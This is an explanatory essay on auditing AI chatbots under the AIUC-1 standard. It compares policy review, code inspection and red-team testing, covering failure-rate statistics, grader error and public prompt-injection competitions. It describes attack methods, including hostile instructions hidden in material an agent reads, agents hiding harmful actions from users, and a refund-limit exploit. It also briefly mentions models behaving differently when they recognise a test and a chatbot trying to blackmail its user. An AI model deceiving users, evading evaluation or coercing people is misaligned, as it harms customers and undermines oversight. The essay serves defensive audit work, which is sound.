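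The other way is to let the chatbot look up any order and add the sentence "Never reveal one customer's information to another" to its prompt. The auditor can confirm that the sentence is there and that the software sends it to the model every time. But the auditor cannot predict from this sentence how the model will respond to a man who claims to be Ana's husband, or to a message that imitates a note from the retailer's security team. The model will probably refuse most of the time, but the auditor cannot estimate how often it will fail by reading the prompt.

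An auditor who finds only the prompt should record a design fault, even if the chatbot passes every test, because the retailer chose to trust the model when it could have used a database rule. This fits AIUC's recommendation that an agent should have no more access than its approved task requires.

### Deterministic and model-dependent safeguards

The database rule is a deterministic safeguard. It follows fixed logic, so a reader can work out what it will do with any input. The sentence in the prompt is a model-dependent safeguard. Its effect depends on what a trained model computes, which nobody can reliably predict by reading.

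Code differs from an AI model in how predictable it is on new inputs, so the word usually used for it, "deterministic", is slightly off. Sensiba describes AI agents as systems that "behave differently on every run", but developers can often switch off most of this variation. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same question would be unpredictable on a question nobody had asked it before.

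Most of the retailer's promises depend on both kinds of safeguard:

| Promise | What an auditor can settle by reading | What depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| A filter checks every answer first | Whether the code calls the filter on every route and holds back answers that have no verdict | Whether the verdict is right |
| No customer sees another's data | Whether the database returns only the logged-in customer's records | Whether the model obeys an instruction to keep other records private |
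| Refunds stay within a limit | Whether the payment system rejects larger amounts | Whether the customer was entitled to a refund below the limit |

A company can sometimes use fixed rules, rather than the model, to keep part of a promise. The retailer's software could insert the number of days for returns from the policy record into a standard sentence, instead of letting the model write it. The chatbot would sound stiffer, but an auditor could check the number by reading the code and the policy record.

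Casper and colleagues hope that auditors will one day also be able to understand a model's internal calculations. Auditors could then find evidence that a type of failure will not happen, as well as examples of failures that do. The researchers cite studies that worked out in detail how networks perform simple tasks, but they describe thorough analysis at larger scale as an open challenge.

### Machine-checked proofs

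People make mistakes when they read code, and large programs are too long for anyone to read with full attention. Formal verification is much stricter. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step. Until recently this took experts years, so few projects attempted it.

AI has made formal verification take far less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The work started from a collection of fuzz tests, which run a program on machine-generated inputs to try to make it crash. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's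 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. These proofs cover every input up to that limit, whereas a fuzz test can run for months and miss the one input that causes a crash.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy the same property, unless the original test checked for that. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should therefore name the verified properties instead of calling software verified. He points out that even the most famous examples,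 the CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel, had bugs after extensive peer review.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They write from experience, since their company, Runtime Verification, does this work commercially. Two of the retailer's promises would translate fairly well into properties to prove: every record the chatbot receives belongs to the logged-in customer, and no answer reaches a customer without a "supported" verdict from the filter. Both may well be provable for a small product, although the proofs would have to assume that the database and the cloud servers work correctly.

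Nobody can write the property that matters most to customers, that the chatbot's answers are faithful to the returns policy, as a mathematical statement. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, a warning against the current enthusiasm for these methods, that anyone who wants to verify a property must first have one. If the policy allows 30 days and the chatbot writes "about a month", two of the retailer's employees could reasonably disagree about whether the answer is faithful. Keles finds this difficulty in all software that is close to its users, and compares such software to a car seat, which has no formula for correctness in the way that an engine might.

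Even a precise property would be hard to prove about the model. To prove that it will never mention a returns period other than 30 days, the retailer would have to follow the model's calculations, which involve billions of weights, for every question a customer could type. Writing a few lines of code that check each draft for any mention of a number of days, and block the draft if the number is wrong, would be much easier. An auditor could read those lines, or prove them correct, without knowing anything about the model.

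### Secrecy, cost and selected excerpts

Companies often refuse access to code because they say it is a trade secret. The retailer also has secrets, including refund rules that would be useful to fraudsters. When Google lobbied the European Union on its draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

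The usual answer to the secrecy objection is supervised access. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the code at the retailer's office on the retailer's computer, and takes no copies. Casper and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They add that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk of leaks, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. They concede that, without outside legal backing, a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on a visiting auditor than on an employee. Brundage and colleagues would let only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. The secrecy objection is weak for a retailer, because its financial auditors already see its payroll and supplier contracts under similar agreements.

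A better objection is that inspection takes more work than black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors can reuse a black-box test on many systems and need not rewrite it when a developer changes the internals. An inspection has to start over with each product. But the retailer's code is much smaller than a model developer's, and the auditor needs to read only the parts relevant to a promise.

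AI can now do much of the reading. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 security flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, have checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real. Such a scan is therefore a good source of leads, but this figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. An auditor needs to know that before concluding that the filter covers every route.

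The faults in the retailer's product also differ in type. The timeout code above does exactly what the engineer intended, and nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies similar bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. Such bugs rarely set off automated detectors. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best, which helps small audit firms without the budget for an elaborate system. Auditors also have an advantage over bug hunters because the company has written the rule down. An auditor can give a model the retailer's promise and its code, and ask it to find every way an answer could reach a customer unchecked.

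The most serious objection to inspection is that the company may choose what the auditor sees. The software vendor Aguardic lists configurations, screenshots of code and logs as the technical evidence for AIUC-1. A screenshot can show the line that calls the filter, but if the retailer crops it there, the auditor won't see that the next two lines let answers through after a timeout, or that the phone app never calls the filter. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to ask for samples, such as prompt templates and records of code changes, which makes sense only if the auditor picks the samples.

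To pick them, the auditor needs to be able to search the whole code base and see a complete list of releases. The auditor can then choose several dates at random and check the fingerprint of the version that was live on each. The retailer could also leave entries out of the logs before handing them over. To check for this, the auditor can ask the live chatbot 30 questions from an ordinary customer account over a few weeks and note the time of each. If any of the questions are missing from the logs, the retailer has handed over an incomplete record.

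## The case for adversarial testing, and what a clean result shows

When an auditor sends the chatbot 30 questions to check the retailer's logs, the answers are also worth reading. If the chatbot gives a customer 90 days to return a coat when the policy allows 30 days, the safeguards have failed that customer, even if the code looks good.

People who attack software for a living tend to trust evidence from adversarial testing most. Customers see the product's answers, and sometimes a refund, but never the filter's code or the incident response plan. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that red-team testing "really grounds everything" in AIUC's audits, because a groundedness filter is no use if it doesn't work. The tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's reply without needing to know how the chatbot worked.

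A failure that others can reproduce is also very hard to explain away. If a tester has twice obtained a stranger's address from the chatbot, the retailer can't defend its promise about customers' data by pointing to a certificate, a signed policy or a well-written database rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" of this kind and can turn up problems nobody had thought to look for.

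Testing also covers parts of the product that nobody at the retailer can inspect, such as the rented model. A test question passes through the search, the prompt, the model and the filter, so it can expose a fault in how they work together. A tester also needs little cooperation from the company, just as the New York State auditors needed only a telephone to find out how the city's hotline handled complaints.

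These advantages apply only to tests that find a problem. When a test finds nothing, its value depends on what the testers tried, how many times they tried it, and who decided that the answers were acceptable.

### How a test is built

AIUC starts with a database of incidents, which Kvist says includes both news stories, such as Air Canada's, and more speculative research findings, such as experiments in which a chatbot tried to blackmail its user. From these AIUC draws up a list of harms and a list of types of attack. Each pairing of a harm with a type of attack is something to test.

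For the retailer, the harms might include invented return terms, refunds over the limit and leaked addresses. The types of attempt might range from persistent pressure to hostile text in a document the chatbot reads. Ordinary questions belong on the list too, because the chatbot can invent an answer for a customer who means no harm. Ten harms and five types of attempt make 50 combinations, and testing each combination 100 times takes 5,000 attempts.

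The tester then has to decide what counts as a failure in each cell, preferably before seeing any answers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes a way to do this for an airline's customer-service agent. The researchers gave an existing set of customer requests to an agent that didn't have the airline's policy, and noted which of its actions broke that policy. Those actions became the attackers' targets. The researchers also distinguish an attacker's success from an agent's mistake. If a hostile message confuses the retailer's chatbot so badly that it refunds nobody, that counts as a mistake by the chatbot and not as a success for the attacker.

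AIUC runs thousands of attempts on each product. Dattani explains on the Security & GRC Decoded podcast episode *The Trust Gap in AI* that AI systems are probabilistic, so one trial shows little about how they will behave over many. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single attempt gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 attempts for 92.5% of prompts, and three attempts per prompt raised the agreement to 95%. Testing takes the first four weeks of AIUC's eight-week certification, and auditors check the policies and code in the last four.

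A person, a program or another language model grades each response. Programs are the best graders where they can do the job. For example, a script can check payment records to see whether a refund exceeded the limit. An answer about returns has to be read, and when there are thousands of answers, a model often reads them.

Someone also has to score how serious each failure is, because a simple count gives every failure the same weight. Thirty answers that get a delivery date wrong by a day probably matter less than one leaked address. AIUC wants insurers to price policies using both the frequency and the severity of failures in its tests, since insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a court case.

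After the developer repairs the faults, the tester tries again. AIUC does a few rounds in each audit and repeats the tests every quarter, and it reports large falls in failure rates between rounds. A retest should include new attempts as well as the old ones, because the developer has seen the old ones. It also needs enough attempts. If a repair only cuts a failure rate from 4% to 2%, a retest of 100 attempts will still find no failures about 13% of the time.

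### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the product did what its safeguards should have prevented. Fifty failures in 5,000 attempts give a rate of 1%. The rate depends as much on the attempts and how the testers count them as on the product itself.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another scored 31%. For each harmful request, there were 392 responses to choose from with the first method and only one with the second. That difference alone could produce a large gap, because a request that works 1% of the time per try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

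For the retailer, a rate of 1% per attempt could therefore be tolerable if a customer tries only once, but alarming if a fraudster can send 392 messages and almost certainly get an improper refund. The audit report should give the rate per attempt, how many attempts a determined person needs to succeed, and whether the retailer limits how often one account can try.

Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. Another study had reported success rates above 80% for attacks meant to get two OpenAI models to help with political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten test requests in that category and found that one would clearly have broken the policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. The retailer's testers could make the same mistake by counting every answer of "about a month" as an invented returns period.

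Two chatbots' failure rates are comparable only if both were measured using the same kinds of attempt, counting method and definition of failure. A buyer who sees 0.5% in one vendor's brochure and 2% in another's can conclude almost nothing from the difference alone.

### Zero failures in 5,000 attempts

Even if the retailer's chatbot gets through all 5,000 attempts without a failure, its failure rate could be above zero. A simple calculation shows how high it could be.

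If the chatbot fails each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

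For 5,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.06%. Medical researchers use the same formula, which they call the rule of three, for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients. In the retailer's test, only 100 of the 5,000 attempts tried to extract an address through hostile text in a document, so the bound for that category is 3%. A chatbot that leaked an address in 3% of those attempts and never failed in the others would have an overall failure rate of 0.06%. An auditor who reports only the overall figure can unintentionally hide a serious weakness, and should give a bound for each category that matters.

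Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the problem from the other side and calculates how often a faulty product would pass. The same formula gives these figures:

| Attempts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
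| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 59% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 37% |

A test of 5,000 attempts is therefore very likely to catch a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts, but will probably miss one that appears once in 10,000. The row for 520 attempts matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

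The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in real tests. Testers tend to write a limited number of templates and vary the wording, and a chatbot that resists one version will probably resist the next. Kaur gives the standard correction. If each template has *m* variants and the results within a template have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* attempts carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the retailer's 5,000 attempts carry about as much information as 1,470 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.06% to roughly 0.2%. The correction is approximate, but it shows why an auditor should ask how many templates the testers wrote as well as how many prompts they sent.

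The bound also holds only for the kind of attempt the testers sampled, so nobody can multiply 0.06% by the 100,000 answers the chatbot sends in a week and promise at most 60 bad ones. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the attack prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The prompts may still be a fair sample of what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. To learn how ordinary customers fare, the retailer's testers should draw a random sample of those customers' questions.

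In real clean results, *n* is often far below 5,000. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 140 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agents carrying out multi-step tasks in a web browser. Attacks that had worked on older models also failed. This is an improvement, but by the rule of three, the failure rate for that kind of attempt could still be about 2%, before any allowance for similarity between attempts. The researchers also set aside two apparent successes because the bank balance used as the correct answer had changed during the experiment. That decision seems right, but it shows how much a result of zero can depend on grading.

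### When the grader is wrong

When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. When a chatbot test finds no failures, the thoroughness of the search depends mostly on the grader.

Suppose that 50 of the chatbot's 5,000 responses are failures, a true failure rate of 1%. A seemingly good grading model catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the 4,950 sound responses. It therefore catches 40 failures, misses 10, and raises about 50 false alarms. The report shows about 90 failures, a rate of 1.8%, but more than half of these are false alarms.

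Chouldechova and colleagues write the general relationship as

reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of sound answers flagged × (1 − true rate)).

When failures are rare, the second term dominates because the grader has so many sound answers to misjudge. If the retailer halves its true failure rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 1.8% to 1.4%. If it eliminates failures, the grader will still report 1%. With these figures, the grader overstates any true rate below about 4.8% and understates any higher one.

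Graders can also make different errors on different products. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of the attempts, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured failure rates are still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the grader's errors are mostly missed failures on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

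A tester who knows the grader's error rates can estimate the true rate from the reported one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people label a sample of responses to measure how often the grader errs, then correcting the reported rate and widening the margin of uncertainty accordingly. In the example, the correction is (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), which recovers the true 1%.

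This works less well for rare failures than the neat result suggests. Suppose people label 200 sound answers and find the grader wrongly flagged two. The grader's true false-alarm rate could easily be 2% instead of 1%, and a 2% rate would be enough to explain every flag in the report. Having people read all 90 flagged responses would be better, since it takes an afternoon and removes the false alarms. The ten missed failures are harder to find because they are spread among the 4,910 responses the grader passed. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about one.

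*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check graded each test conversation as a pass or a fail. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. An auditor who applied the rule of three to the automatic result would have wrongly reported a failure rate below about 3%, even with correct arithmetic.

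The model that graded these conversations often detected the problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring sheet had only three headings, for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes about shopping cart or order confirmation faults under tone of voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study covers one company's product, so its figures may not apply elsewhere, but auditors should still run a few known failures through any grading system and check that the final result marks them as failures.

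Graders have particular trouble with the strange text that attacks can produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several published grading models with 6,642 labels from people and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance under attack conditions. Many attacks appeared more successful than they were because the grader wrongly marked their responses as harmful. The sample was harder to grade than an ordinary mix because it contained only responses that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful. The models under attack were also older open models. A current model may well grade better, but a tester should have to show that with labelled responses from the product under audit.

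### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a public competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a specific harmful outcome for the attackers to cause, such as the disclosure of another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 language models, whose names the organisers concealed. AI graders first judged whether an attack had succeeded, and human experts settled appeals.

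The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, about 3.4%, caused policy violations. The report also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently calculated per session, and a session can contain several attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on all the target behaviours.

Attackers in the competition succeeded 5.7% of the time when they addressed the agent directly and 27.1% of the time when they placed hostile instructions in material that the agent read. For forbidden actions, such as an improper purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. If the retailer's chatbot also reads emails or product reviews, a test limited to messages in the chat window would miss the more dangerous route. Because the competition used simulated tools, its results show how often agents tried to take forbidden actions, some of which a spending limit in a real payment system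 might have stopped.

The researchers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one try per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten tries the figure approached 100% for most models.

A later competition tested only hostile instructions in outside material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes from about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The task was harder because attackers had to make the agent both do something harmful and leave it out of its reply to the user. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program that checked the agent's actions and a language model that scored the reply had to agree that the attack had succeeded.

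Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus still failed at least once on 13 of the 37 behaviours in the final results. At a rate of 0.5%, a tester who made only 100 attempts would have had a 61% chance of seeing no successful attacks. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

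Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as measures of security in real products. The attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers often would not have this information. The attackers also spread their efforts unevenly over models and scenarios. But they had to succeed with a single message, while a real attacker can often adapt over a long conversation.

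Developers have since released stronger models, so neither competition shows which model to buy today. Attackers have also improved. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI that substantially outperformed the human participants on scenarios from the later competition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated that competition through August 2026 and has also organised a three-week public contest with prizes for attacks on agents in production. Contests like this are closer to what an auditor needs because they also test the software around the model.

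### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test sends the chatbot the same attacks every time. It costs little to run and lets the retailer compare this month's chatbot with last month's, so it is a sensible check after every change to the prompt or the policies. But developers can tune a product to pass it, and old attacks become less effective as models improve.

In an adaptive test, the attacker studies each response and changes approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A clean result on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined fraudster. If the retailer's chatbot can pay out money, its audit should include people or software that can adapt their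 attacks to its responses.

Adaptive tests complicate the statistics. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, the auditor has to start again with a different expert who knows nothing of the first attempt. A tester who sets *n* to 100 in the 3/*n* formula will greatly overstate what the test shows.

One adaptive campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if the attackers succeed much more often against faulty products than acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks into a faulty product 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that team fails, the odds that the product is faulty fall by a factor of nine. If a faulty product fails once in 1,000 fixed attempts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean attempts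 to lower the odds as much. But if the team breaks into acceptable products 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third.

An auditor can estimate how good the attackers are by giving them a product with a known fault. The retailer could remove the refund limit from a copy of its chatbot and include that copy in the test without telling the attackers which is which. If they can't get an improper refund out of that copy either, their failure against the real one shows very little. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such comparison models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

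Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Red-team testing has no natural stopping point. Kvist describes when to stop as a judgement about cost and confidence, and concedes that any system can be breached with enough effort. The audit report should therefore describe the testers' effort, including how many people attacked the product, for how long and with what knowledge of it, so that readers can judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

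### Why a failure proves more than a pass

The retailer promises that no customer will see another customer's data. One confirmed leak disproves this, even if every later test finds none. To confirm a leak, the tester has to check that the address belongs to a real customer, because the grader may have mistaken an invented address for a leak. Repeating the attack also helps, although an attack that works only half the time still reveals a serious fault. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some of them failed.

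Suppose the retailer had instead promised only that fewer than 1% of answers would be wrong. One wrong answer in 520 wouldn't disprove that, and would even count in the retailer's favour, since a product with a 1% failure rate should have produced about five. Kaur compares a product that fails 1% of the time with one that fails half as often, and calculates that a single failure in 520 attempts shifts the odds towards the better product by a factor of nearly seven, while a clean run shifts them by a factor of about 14. A clean result is therefore informative about a promise of this kind, because at a 1% failure rate testers would expect to see some failures.

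For rare and serious harms, a failure is far stronger evidence than a pass. If the chatbot leaks an address once in 100,000 attempts, a test would need about 300,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of catching it. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, people should stop asking for larger tests and require a different kind of evidence. The retailer's auditor can check the database rule, which, if correct, keeps one customer's orders out of another's chat on every attempt, including those that no tester has thought of.

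## The case for requiring all three kinds of evidence

An auditor who checks the database rule because no test could be large enough is already combining two kinds of evidence. AIUC's founders want auditors to do this for every product they certify, and also to read the company's policies. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that policies and code show which safeguards a company has, and that red-team testing shows whether they work.

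On this view, audits should require all three kinds of evidence because each misses faults that another can catch. The signed forms didn't show that the monthly test was poor, testers would probably have missed the filter's timeout, and reading the prompt couldn't show how often the model would fail to follow it.

The founders also have a commercial reason. While writing AIUC-1, they spoke to more than 500 people, mostly at companies that buy or deploy AI. They found that buyers were sending vendors long lists of questions and sometimes giving up on the purchase. A single report on policies, safeguards and test results would answer most of those questions. Kvist adds that much of the standard is about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks. A buyer therefore learns more from the report behind an AIUC-1 certificate than from the certificate.

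### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC published the July 2026 text of the standard with its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board's consultation report. The text has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each requirement lists controls a company should have and others it may add.

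Some requirements come in pairs, with one requiring safeguards and the other requiring tests. D003 requires safeguards that stop an agent from misusing its tools, the connections through which it acts, such as the retailer's link to the payment system. D004 requires outside experts to test the agent's use of those tools at least every three months. Similarly, D001 requires safeguards against invented answers, and D002 requires outside experts to test for them at least every three months.

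Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests. These tests cover hostile inputs, harmful answers, off-topic answers, risks specific to the customer, invented answers and the use of tools. Most of the 15 accountability requirements call for documents and records, such as the failure plans in E001 to E003. That is often sensible, because red-teaming can't check some things, such as a list of the countries where a company processes data. But A005, which requires safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another, has no matching test. A tester working on D004 has to try to reach restricted information, and would probably try to get a stranger's address from the retailer's chatbot. The retailer should still ask to see those attempts in the results.

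The two requirements on society, F001 on cyberattacks and F002 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are weaker. Under both, the company must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. The main evidence for each is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a company can satisfy them with that developer's document. Kvist says these societal risks were the most disputed part of the standard, because few individual buyers worry about them, and that AIUC wanted inexpensive checks. This is a fair compromise for a customer-support chatbot, but it conflicts with AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board that a model supplier's documents cannot by themselves show that a particular deployment is under control.

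AIUC-1 therefore requires all three kinds of evidence somewhere in the audit of each product, but not for every safeguard. Some requirements don't apply to every product, and a few are optional, including C009, which covers letting users pause or stop the agent.

Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests, reviews the results and issues a certificate that lasts one year. AIUC also writes the standard, and combining these roles creates a conflict of interest that it has to manage. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, earned the certificate in May, adding it to an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

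One objection to requiring all three kinds of evidence is the cost. Kvist broadly confirmed that prices range from five to six figures, depending on the size of the product. According to Dattani, AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, spent a handful of hours of its security team's time, mostly on collecting evidence. The smallest customer, with two or three employees, needed help building its safeguards. Most of the effort there went into making the product safer, which is hard to count as a burden of the audit.

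### One refund, from promise to decision

AIUC's example of an unauthorised refund shows how the three kinds of evidence fit together. It starts from the objective that the agent use only approved tools, within its assigned limits. Suppose the retailer's policy allows the chatbot to refund up to $100 per order, and only to the card used for payment.

The auditor first looks at the configuration. The chatbot has two approved tools, one to look up an order and one to refund the original card, and the payment system rejects any refund above $100. The past month's records show every use of the refund tool, and no refund exceeds the limit, so the safeguard looks sound so far.

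A tester buys a coat for $270 and asks the chatbot for $90 back because of a loose button. The chatbot pays. The tester asks for another $90 because the parcel came late, and a third $90 because the colour is wrong, and receives both. The policy limits the total refund for each order, but the payment system applies that limit to each refund separately.

A very careful reader might have spotted this mismatch without a test, but the test alone would not have been enough. The tester needed the policy to know that $270 was too much, and without the configuration, the retailer might have blamed the model and rewritten the prompt. Now that the auditor knows what to look for, they can return to the records and add up the refunds for each order to see whether any real customers have found the same trick.

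After the retailer changes the limit to apply to the whole order, the tester should at least repeat the three requests. The tester should also try new routes, such as requesting refunds through the website and the phone app at the same moment, in case both requests pass the check before either refund is recorded.

In AIUC's example, the report then lists the pass criteria, the tester's findings, the company's repairs, the retest result, the remaining risk, any conditions on approval, and the level at which monitoring should raise an alarm. The remaining risk is that customers talk the chatbot into refunds below $100 that they aren't entitled to. If the retailer expects 500 dishonest attempts a month and 2% succeed, it will lose at most about $1,000 a month.

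AIUC lets the company that deploys the agent decide whether that is acceptable, rather than the auditor or the supplier. The retailer might accept the loss because hiring staff would cost more. It could also require a person to approve the larger refunds, which AIUC-1 lists as an optional control.

### How far failure rates fall

The founders' best evidence that their process improves products is a reported drop in failure rates. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that in the first round of testing, a product sometimes fails up to 25% of certain kinds of attack. After the company adds safeguards such as a filter or monitoring, he said, AIUC often sees those rates drop by 90%.

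A fall from 25% to 2.5% would be a large improvement, and there is no reason to doubt that the first round finds real faults. But at 2.5%, one attempt in 40 would still succeed, which is a good rate for a fraudster who can keep trying. Kvist himself says that there are no panaceas and that safeguards remain an open research problem.

The figures also leave out how many products and attempts they cover, and how many of the attacks in the later rounds were new. The last omission matters most. Suppose the retailer's engineers study the successful attacks and block 90% of them, mostly by recognising their wording, but the same repair stops only 30% of new attacks of the same kind. A retest would show a failure rate of 2.5% with the old attacks and 17.5% with new ones. Only the second rate indicates how well the chatbot will resist a fraudster who has never seen AIUC's list.

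The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, raised this problem, citing the study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which adaptive attackers beat published defences. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new incidents and research to its tests every quarter. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. AIUC could settle the matter by publishing two failure rates for each retest, one for repeated attacks and one for new ones.

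Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. If a tester measures 50 categories and then retests the worst one, its result will often improve without any repair, because it ranked worst partly by chance. With 100 attempts per category, this effect could account for a drop of several percentage points, but not plausibly for a drop from 25% to 2.5%.

### Two other layered schemes

HITRUST, an American organisation whose security certificates are common in health care, also looks at several kinds of evidence, but it adds up the scores. In its most thorough assessment, it scores each requirement on policy (15% of the total), procedure (20%), implementation (40%), measurement (10%) and management (15%). A company with perfect documents and no working control would score 35 out of 100 on that requirement, while one with a fully implemented control and nothing in writing would score 40.

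Those two scores are surprisingly close, given that only the second company protects anybody. HITRUST also averages scores across groups of requirements, so a strong result in one area can partly offset a weak one in another. This works well for judging the maturity of a large organisation's whole security programme, but poorly for checking a single promise. If the retailer's database returns other people's orders, a good written procedure does not make up for the harm. HITRUST's lighter assessments score only implementation, which suggests that it considers implementation the most essential layer.

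Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, take a different approach in their proposal for developers of the most capable models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

| Level | What the auditor does | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system from outside for a few weeks or months, reads selected documents and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
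| 2, moderate | Spends months or more on logs, incident records and wider interviews, and repeats some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Watches the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Adds checks on the computing hardware, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

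They estimated very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

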